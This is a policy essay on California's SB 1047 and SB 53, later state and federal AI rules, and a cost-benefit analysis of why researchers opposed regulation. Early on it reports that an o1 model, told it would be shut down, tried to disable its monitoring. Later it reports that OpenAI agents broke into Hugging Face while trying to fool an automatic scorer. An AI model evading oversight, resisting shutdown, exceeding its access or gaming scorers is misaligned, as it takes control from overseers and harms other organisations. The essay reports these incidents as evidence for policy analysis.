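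Li's 2024 essay concentrated on the harm SB 1047 might do, but the report she later co-led discussed the dangers of AI much more. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that evidence had grown since the March draft that models might help novices with weapons and that developers might lose control of their models. They cited a test in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists. In another experiment, OpenAI's o1 was told that its developers were monitoring it and would shut it down if it pursued its goal, and it tried to disable the monitoring in 5 percent of cases. The group thought such experiments probably did not show an immediate risk, but it treated loss of control as a problem for policymakers.

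### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Wiener based SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on the report, and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, credits the working group with "sound principles". The table compares that text with the final text of SB 1047. "Large developers" have more than $500 million in yearly revenue, including their affiliates' revenue.

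| Subject | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing; some costly fine-tuned versions | More than 10^26 operations, with no minimum cost |
| Who has the full duties | Every developer of a covered model | Large developers only |
| Harm in question | Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident |
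| Safety plan | Write it before training and publish a redacted copy | Large developers publish a plan and follow it |
| Release | Prohibited if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No prohibition; every developer publishes a short report on the model, and large developers add summaries of their risk assessments |
| Use inside the company | Assess the model before any use beyond training and evaluation | Large developers send the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments, normally every three months |
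| Other people's modified versions | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm from them | No separate duty |
| Shutdown | Be able to stop the model and all copies under the developer's control | No duty |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No duty, but large developers say how far outside evaluators took part |
| Safety incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
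| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Enforcement | Damages, court orders, and penalties of up to 10 percent of the computing cost, or 30 percent for later violations | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| Public computing cluster | A plan for CalCompute, if the legislature pays for it | The same |

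SB 53 removed the main target of the argument about liability. Senator Scott Wiener's office said in a press release, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, that the law "does not impose any new liability for harms caused by AI systems". Victims can still sue under ordinary negligence law. The largest penalty for a single violation is less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's yearly revenue. SB 53 also does more than SB 1047 to reassure people who build on other companies' models. It counts someone as a frontier developer only if they have themselves used, or plan to use, more than 10^26 operations, which is far more than a student would use to fine-tune a downloaded model.

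SB 53 reaches further than SB 1047 in two ways. It has no minimum cost, so it will cover cheaper models as computing prices fall, though smaller companies will have only the lighter duties. Its exclusion for public information is also narrower. Under SB 1047, a developer could argue that a weaker AI model already gave the same dangerous answers. SB 53 excludes only information available "from a source other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose model of any size).

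The law is also weaker than the working group's report in several places. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists changes that Wiener made to address opposition. He dropped the yearly audits planned from 2030, removed protections for contractors who blow the whistle, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The law also does not protect outside researchers who test models without a company's permission. Revenue is also the kind of company-wide measure that the group had cautioned against, though SB 53 combines it with computing power.

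A large developer writes its own safety plan and must follow it. It can weaken an inconvenient promise in the plan, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Because the attorney general can penalise a company for breaking a strict promise, a cautious lawyer may recommend vague ones.

The duty to report incidents is narrow too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, SB 53 was in force, but the attack did not kill or injure anyone. Damage to another company's computers counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, which for property means more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI might still have had to report the attack under a clause on models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, if the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The agents were mainly trying to fool an automatic scorer, so it is debatable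 whether the clause applied.

### Li's welcome and Ng's remaining objection

Li welcomed SB 53 on the day Newsom signed it. In a joint statement in the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), she, Chayes and Cuéllar said that the law "moves us towards" the principles in their report. They also wanted AI policy to continue to emphasise scientific review and keep America ahead. The wording is measured, and contributors to a governor's press release are unlikely to criticise a law he has just signed. But Li did not have to contribute, and the statement is the clearest support any of the five best-known opponents has given to a frontier law.

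Li may have supported SB 53 without changing her mind. In August 2024 she had already accepted that policy should restrict AI and had offered to work with Wiener on a better law. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement, adds no liability for misuse and leaves academic users alone, so it avoids the harms she had predicted. It does apply to developers of general-purpose models and address catastrophic risk, so her statement suggests that she could accept a law that did both, at least when the duties were mostly to publish and report.

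Coverage in Ng's newsletter, The Batch, was less favorable. An unsigned article, *California Builds AI Regulatory Regime*, covered SB 53 and three other laws that Newsom signed within a month. One regulates chatbots that talk to minors, another requires labels on AI-generated media, and the third stops defendants from escaping responsibility by claiming that an AI system acted on its own. The article called these laws better than SB 1047 for users, innovators and businesses, but criticized some of them for repeating "a major mistake" by placing burdens on models instead of applications. It objected even to disclosure requirements.

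The article is unsigned, but its argument is the one Ng made against SB 1047. If it represents his view, he never objected only to the cost of liability or the effect on small companies, since SB 53 greatly reduced both. His disagreement with Li is therefore one of principle, with fairly small practical consequences. Ng told the Senate in 2023 that large platforms should give information to agencies, academics and journalists. A company with more than $500 million in revenue and a frontier model is likely to run a popular application too, so his proposal would probably require it to disclose a good deal. It would not cover a model the company uses only internally.

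Andreessen Horowitz also kept to its earlier position. Collin McCune, its head of government affairs, said lawmakers should "target harmful uses" and claimed that SB 53 put startups at a disadvantage. That claim is hard to reconcile with the bill's $500 million revenue threshold. OpenAI objected to different rules in different states.

### New York, Illinois and SB 813

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states while New York was considering its own bill, the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, as SB 1047 would have, while SB 53 gives them 15 days. Mondaq, a legal news service, reported in April 2026 that the RAISE Act would take effect on 1 January 2027.

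Bommasani and colleagues noted that in 2025 Illinois legislators were also considering a bill to make frontier developers publish safety protocols and undergo yearly outside audits. Li, Ng, LeCun, Howard, Stoica, Kapoor and Narayanan are not known to have commented on the RAISE Act or on SB 315, a later Illinois measure on frontier models.

California's SB 813 is more relevant to what the opponents said in 2024. The version that Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025 would have let state-approved private organisations certify developers who volunteered. Certified developers would have had a defence against some lawsuits over harm caused by their models. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the idea, published an *Open Letter* in which scholars called the framework "a novel and promising approach".

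None of the seven researchers has taken a known position on SB 813, which would have reduced liability for developers certified by an outside body. Howard, Li and Ng had all feared that liability would stop developers from publishing models. But Ng might reject certification because it regulates the technology, and Howard might see it as another opportunity for capture. Their opinions of the bill would show whether they objected more to liability or to certification.

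### Attempts to override state laws

Congress can replace state AI laws with national ones or forbid states to legislate, which is called federal preemption. In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into President Trump's spending bill. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom released the working group's report in response, and warned in *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025) that the moratorium would override California's bans on AI-generated child pornography and robocall scams. The Senate rejected the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 that summer (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

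Ng regretted the outcome, but conceded after the vote that a blanket ten-year ban had perhaps gone too far. He thought a moratorium of about two years, limited to the most problematic proposals, might have had a better chance. He argued that regulators needed time to understand AI's real risks and benefits, and that businesses struggle to comply with a patchwork of state laws. The narrower version would also have suited his general position better, because a blanket moratorium could have blocked state rules on applications, such as laws against deepfakes, which are the kind of rule he favours.

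Preemption soon came up again. On 17 November, there were reports that House Republican leaders might attach it to the annual defence bill, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025), a paper for the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank. In December, Trump issued an executive order that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". An order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the administration still needed Congress. A commentary from the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) argued that preemption would require a bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of the federal government involved.

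Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, attempted such a compromise in the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of June 2026. The draft would override state laws on model development for three years. This is close to Ng's suggestion, since the override is temporary and aimed at the kind of law he dislikes most, but he has made no known comment on the draft.

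Li has not taken a known position on preemption either, but her working group wanted states to coordinate their rules and leave room for federal action that protects consumers to a comparable degree. SB 53 follows this advice on incident reports. California can let a developer follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict. A moratorium without federal standards would not meet the group's condition of comparable protection.

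### The calls to slow down in 2026

In September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to "pace the frontier" and Altman agreed. Their proposal went well beyond anything in SB 53. According to The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*, Sacks thought Anthropic and OpenAI already had a selfish reason to slow down voluntarily, because they could face enormous product liability if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack. Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer at LeCun's former employer, Meta, said that alignment could become "the gating factor for scaling" near the frontier.

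LeCun had not moved in that direction. In his October interview he dismissed the fear of extinction, the main reason for a slowdown, but he is not known to have discussed Amodei's specific proposals.

The table gives the known positions of all seven researchers. "None known" means there is no known public statement, which does not imply neutrality or consent.

| Researcher | Working group and SB 53 | RAISE Act, SB 315 and SB 813 | Federal preemption | Calls to slow down in 2026 |
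|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | Co-led the group; welcomed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 | None known | None known | None known |
| Ng | His newsletter preferred the 2025 laws to SB 1047 but objected to burdens on models | None known | Favoured a short, limited moratorium in 2025 | None known |
| LeCun | None known | None known | None known | Dismissed the fear of extinction on 1 October 2026 |
| Howard | None known | None known | None known | None known |
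| Stoica | Reviewed the group's draft of March 2025; none known on SB 53 | None known | None known | None known |
| Narayanan | Reviewed the same draft; none known on SB 53 | None known | None known | None known |
| Kapoor | None known | None known | None known | None known |

None of the seven is known to have withdrawn an earlier objection to SB 1047 or to licensing. Stoica came closest to supporting SB 53 in July 2025, two months before Newsom signed it, when he, Li and others recommended that major AI companies disclose more. SB 53 mainly requires disclosure, so he probably had little reason to oppose it, though he could have disliked its thresholds.

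LeCun's silence on SB 53 is harder to interpret. In December 2024 he had asked governments not to make it legally risky to distribute open AI platforms, and SB 53 adds little such risk, because a company can publish a model's weights if it also publishes a report. Yet less than two months after Newsom signed the law, LeCun warned Senator Murphy about regulatory capture. He may have found SB 53 tolerable, or not worth commenting on.

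Howard had the most specific reasons to criticise SB 53, because it kept two features he had objected to. It defines an AI model in the same words as SB 1047, and he had traced that wording to definitions of AI systems. It also counts publishing a model's weights as deploying the model, although he had asked lawmakers to treat the two differently. Because SB 53 attaches no liability to these definitions, they do much less harm to open developers than he had feared in 2024. He is not known to have said whether this satisfied him.

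## Testing the two explanations for the dissent

Li may have welcomed SB 53 because she had objected only to SB 1047's heavier duties, or because people will accept a law with light duties whatever they think of the danger. Most opponents behaved in similarly ambiguous ways. They may have opposed SB 1047 because they thought alignment was easy and saw little to prevent, or because they thought this kind of law would do more harm than good. The two explanations predict different reactions to other laws and to new evidence.

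| Test | Prediction if a belief in easy alignment explains the dissent | Prediction if views of regulation explain it | Known behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone proposes a different rule that also costs developers a lot | They oppose it | They support it if it suits their view of regulation | Howard proposed rules for deployment, and Ng proposed rules for widely used applications |
| Evidence of misalignment grows | They soften | They still oppose the same kind of rule | LeCun has not softened |
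| They assume that the danger is real | Their objection fails | Their objection stands | Howard's main case against licences assumes that AI becomes extremely powerful |
| Amendments reduce the burden | They stay opposed unless the remaining cost is tiny | They soften | Anthropic moved to qualified support, while LeCun and Stoica still asked for a veto |

Howard fits the explanation about regulation best. His argument assumed a future in which AI is dangerous, and his deployment rules might have restricted a developer testing an agent more than SB 1047 would have. Ng is harder to place. He would put real burdens on large applications, so he does not object to every burdensome rule. But his newsletter opposed even disclosure duties on models, as would someone who thinks models are harmless.

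The explanation about alignment predicts that evidence of danger would soften the dissenters. LeCun's dismissal of the July attack on Hugging Face does not necessarily refute it, because he blamed the sandboxes and did not accept the attack as such evidence. Someone who thinks the danger is high could make the same diagnosis. Forlini noted that an OpenAI safety researcher had also complained of the laboratories' poor grasp of cybersecurity, and had named it as a main reason why AI may cause "great harm to the world". LeCun's refusal to soften shows that his estimate of the risk has stayed low, but not whether that estimate is the reason he dislikes the laws.

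### A simple cost-benefit model

The two explanations are easier to separate with a simple rule for deciding whether to support a bill:

p × e × L > C

Here p is the probability of a catastrophe, e is the share of that risk the bill would remove, and L is the loss if it happens. C is the harm the bill would cause, including any loss of safety research. Beliefs about how hard alignment is mainly affect a researcher's estimate of p, while views of regulation mainly affect the estimates of e and C.

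The table sets L at 1,000 in every case. All its numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of these quantities for SB 1047.

| Person and law | p | e | C | p × e × L | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried about AI but doubts that the bill would work | 10% | 1% | 2 | 1 | Oppose |
| Less worried but expects the bill to work | 1% | 30% | 2 | 3 | Support |
| Sees almost no danger and thinks the bill would remove all of it | 0.1% | 100% | 2 | 1 | Oppose |
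| Sees almost no danger and considers a cheap disclosure law | 0.1% | 10% | 0.05 | 0.1 | Support |
| Worried about AI and thinks the bill would make it less safe | 10% | −1% | 2 | −1 | Oppose |

The person who puts the risk at 10 percent opposes the bill, and the person who puts it at 1 percent supports it. With these values of L and C, a supporter must believe that p × e is above 0.2 percent. To support the bill, someone at 10 percent must therefore believe it would remove more than 2 percent of the risk, and someone at 1 percent must believe it would remove more than 20 percent. If p is below 0.2 percent, a bill with this cost isn't worth passing even if it removes all the risk. A doctoral researcher made the general point in a comment on Marcus's blog that people only need an estimate of "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, as it relates to specific decisions.

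The fourth case weakens one of the tests above. Li's support for SB 53 is consistent with both a low estimate of the risk and a dislike of SB 1047's methods, because a person who sees almost no danger can still accept a law that imposes almost no burden. Only support for another burdensome rule would distinguish between the two explanations.

Opponents of SB 1047 made claims about p, e and C. In the messages attached to the *Open Letter* for a veto, Rohan Tandon, a manager at Panther Labs, called AI "overblown marketing" and did not expect anything like general intelligence within 100 years (p). Travis Porco thought that existing laws already covered malicious use, so a new one would add little (e). Jeffrey Quesnelle, the founder of Nous Research, wrote that his company had begun moving its offices out of California (C). Chilson's warning that companies would copy one another's safety practices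 implies that e is negative. A commenter on a blog post in favour of the bill described how that could happen: every company complies, but a disaster happens anyway, and they all fail in the same way because they took the same precautions. Anyone who believes this has more reason to oppose the bill if p is higher.

One weakness of the model is that its terms are not independent. If alignment is hard, p is higher, but e may be lower, since a developer could follow its safety plan and still miss the problem. C may also be higher, because the safety research that Gonzalez expected the bill to prevent would be worth more. If losing that research raised C from 2 to 4, the supporter in the second row of the table would become an opponent. A person could therefore go from thinking alignment is easy to thinking it is hard without becoming more supportive of SB 1047.

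*In Support of SB 1047*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes an extreme version of this. Aaronson, who had just finished two years at OpenAI, thought people could back the bill without expecting a sudden AI takeover. He wrote that to somebody who did expect one, the bill might seem "a piece of tissue paper in the path of an approaching tank". He thought the bill would help most if the dangers grew gradually and governments had time to respond.

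Aaronson also argued that people who find it ridiculous to imagine current AI causing serious harm should not mind liability, which costs almost nothing unless there is harm. One of his commenters pointed out that he had overlooked the duties that apply even if nothing goes wrong, but a developer that can spend $100 million on training could probably have afforded those. A low estimate of the danger can explain why LeCun saw no benefit in the bill. But he also predicted that it would "essentially kill open source AI", which required a further belief, for instance that courts would make mistakes or that frightened companies would stop publishing models.

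### Misuse and alignment in the model

Alignment difficulty is only one part of p, because most of the harms that the *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* lists involve misuse. Someone could therefore support the bill while believing that alignment is completely solved. If misuse alone has a probability of 1 percent and the bill removes a quarter of it, the benefit is 2.5, more than the cost of 2.

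Alignment still has some bearing on misuse, because a model that is hard to train reliably will more often fail to refuse harmful requests. But an opponent who thought alignment was easy also needed a reason to discount misuse, and the reasons Ng and LeCun gave were not about alignment. Ng argued that bioweapons would remain very hard to make, and LeCun argued that models mostly repeat existing knowledge.

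Estimates of p(doom) are a poor measure of p for the same reason. They concern extinction or something close to it, while SB 1047 covered damage of $500 million or more. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explained that some people who give such estimates mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Hinton's estimate is 10 to 20 percent in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) and about 50 percent in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). Differences this large are enough to change the model's result.

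### People who share one belief and differ on another

Comparing people who agree about the risk and disagree about the bill, or the reverse, is the nearest thing to an experiment.

| View of the risk | Supported SB 1047 | Opposed SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| High | Hinton, Hendrycks | No clear case among prominent researchers |
| Low risk of extinction | Marcus | LeCun, Pope |
| No public estimate | Some of the academics who signed the letter in support | Li, Howard, Stoica |

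LeCun and Pope both opposed the bill, and both think AI can be kept under control, though for very different technical reasons. Axios quotes LeCun as saying that any figure for p(doom) is a wild guess but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". *The Economics of p(doom)* puts him at "a confident 0%". Pope and his co-author put the risk of extinction at about 1 percent. The supporter in the model has the same p, so if Pope used a similar calculation, his opposition also required a low e or a high C. His worry that regulation can strengthen large, centralised organisations would account for one or the other. The explanation about alignment predicts that LeCun and Pope would agree, but both also distrust concentrated control over AI, so we cannot tell from this comparison which belief mattered.

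Marcus is a more useful case. In June 2023 he told a reporter, "I'm not personally that concerned about extinction risk, at least for now" (Jammot, 2023, *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*). Like LeCun, he doubts that language models will lead to general intelligence. Yet a year later he called SB 1047's restraints "modest (to my taste)" and wanted the bill made stronger. He differed from Ng because he thought compliance would be cheap for anyone able to spend $100 million on training, and that without liability developers would leave society to pay for up to half a billion dollars of damage, not because he expected human extinction. In the model's terms, he had a smaller C than Ng and counted losses far short of extinction.

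Marcus later raised his estimate of the chance of extinction to "maybe 3%" in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically* (July 2025). Two months earlier, he had thought extinction vanishingly unlikely. His reason was the combination of Elon Musk's power and xAI's failure to control its Grok model, which had praised Hitler. He still feared bad actors more than malicious machines. The policies he asked for, including liability, audits and international treaties, resembled what he had wanted when his estimate was much lower, so his views on regulation, at least, did not depend on a high p(doom).

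The comparison between Marcus and LeCun is flawed, however, because they agree about extinction and the limits of language models but disagree about alignment. Marcus called the idea of aligning a model through training data alone "a mess", and he doubted it could work without systems able to represent and reason about moral principles. His support for the bill is good evidence that a low estimate of extinction risk does not automatically lead to opposition, but it doesn't show that someone who thought alignment was easy would also back the bill.

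Marcus signed the academics' letter alongside Hinton, Bengio and Russell, so people with a range of risk estimates can evidently support such a bill, though the letter gives no example of a supporter who put the risk at zero. Hendrycks, whose centre's political arm co-sponsored the bill, was at the high end among its backers. From the New World's *Need to Know*, a collection of material against the bill, quotes the journalist Tim Lee as reporting that Hendrycks put p(doom) at 80 percent.

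Li gave no estimate. She opposed one frontier law and welcomed another within 14 months, while the papers she co-wrote treated the risks as growing. Her position changed after the law did, which fits the explanation about regulation, though a small enough C would also account for it.

### The missing high-risk opponent

If views of regulation alone were enough to produce opposition, some researchers who thought AI very dangerous should have opposed SB 1047 as the wrong law. No prominent researcher is known to have rated the risk high and opposed the final bill. Amodei comes closest. He told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly", and in 2024 his company, Anthropic, asked for changes to the bill before giving it qualified support. Kohler reported that Anthropic at the time saw a trend towards serious misuse within perhaps one to three years,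 and doubted that Congress or the market would deal with catastrophic risks in time. Amodei's fears did not make him accept every version of the bill, but they may have helped persuade him once the legislature had changed the terms he disliked.

Altman had also warned of extinction, and OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should regulate instead. He is an executive whose company the bill would have covered, so his case is weak evidence about researchers. Kallenborn, who signed the veto letter, thought the risks were worth worrying about but did not call them high.

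The gap is the best evidence that estimates of risk mattered. It suggests that people who feared AI most tended to forgive the bill's faults, and that its opponents felt less pressure to. But few opponents gave any estimate, and some may privately think the risk is high. Someone who agreed with the comparison to tissue paper may also have seen no point in campaigning for or against the bill. And the gap concerns risk of every kind, so it cannot show that the opponents thought alignment was easy.

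### Field's survey of experts

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind experts' estimates of existential risk from AI. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 responded. About two thirds of them were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent worked on AI safety. They rated their familiarity with several concepts and their agreement with nine statements, then read a short passage and rated the statements again.

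Field found two clusters of beliefs. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to want artificial general intelligence sooner and to agree that future systems would have no goals of their own, that catastrophic risks were overstated and that "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and gave safety research a higher priority.

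The clusters overlapped a good deal. In the whole sample, 43 percent agreed that catastrophic risks were generally overstated, but 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both. Only 17 percent thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. So a researcher who calls the warnings exaggerated may still take the subject seriously, as Li does in her papers.

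Field suggested that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with its premises. His example was instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Only 21 percent of respondents said they knew it well or fairly well, and those who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated. But the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in answers. Scepticism may also cause the unfamiliarity, because people who find the subject implausible have less reason to read about it. And the passages, which included one by Russell on alignment, barely changed anyone's mind. Unfamiliarity is an especially weak explanation for LeCun's dissent, because he has argued with safety researchers in public for years.

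The sample was small, and only 87 people got past the reading. Field warned that people already interested in safety may have been more likely to respond, and the safety researchers, about ten at most, came largely from one fellowship programme. He reported no question about regulation, so the survey cannot show how either cluster would have voted on SB 1047. It does suggest why the two explanations are hard to separate. If people who believe AI is controllable usually also want to build it quickly, many opponents will hold both views, and an outsider cannot tell which view alone would have led them to oppose a bill.

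### Why stated reasons may not be the causes

People choose public arguments partly for their power to persuade. An opponent who thinks the danger is imaginary may still talk about startups and universities, because a governor can accept that argument without taking a position on the future of AI. Someone who dislikes regulation in general may also come to find warnings of catastrophe unconvincing because they lead to laws he does not want. LeCun worries more about regulatory capture than about extinction, and his concern about the first and doubts about the second reinforce each other.

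Some opponents gave both reasons at once. The University of California researchers quoted by CalChamber complained about economic damage and "hypothetical public benefits" in the same sentence, which is in effect a claim of high C and low p × e. The AI researcher Kenneth Stanley said it "almost seems like science fiction to see an actual bill like this", but added that a narrower bill would be more useful, according to Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*. Readers can't tell from such statements which objection would have been enough on its own.

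The only strong reason Aaronson could find for many technology leaders' opposition was that they expected people who feared catastrophe to demand much more once the law recognised those fears. He suspected that the bill's actual clauses were irrelevant to the opponents. If so, amendments would not have won them over, and LeCun and Stoica did stay opposed after August. But the final text still left developers partly responsible for other people's versions of their models, so both men also had a reason to oppose it that was unrelated to later laws. Aaronson's theory fits Li badly, since she helped write the principles for the next law.

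Former OpenAI employees doubted Altman's stated reasons on similar grounds. According to DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI's opposition to AI safety bill*, they wrote that he had "repeatedly called for AI regulation" but opposed it once it was proposed. His behaviour is equally consistent with sincerely preferring federal law and with supporting only laws that are unlikely to pass. His response to a federal bill identical to SB 1047 would have distinguished the two explanations.

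Researchers could be tested in the same way. A survey could describe hypothetical laws to the people who signed the letters for and against SB 1047, randomly varying the cost, the kind of duty and the assumed probability of disaster. If opponents changed their answers mainly when the probability rose, their estimate of the risk would be the main reason for their opposition. If they changed them mainly when a disclosure duty of equal cost replaced a licence or liability, the main reason would be their view of regulation. Asking separately about misuse and misalignment would show whether alignment difficulty mattered.
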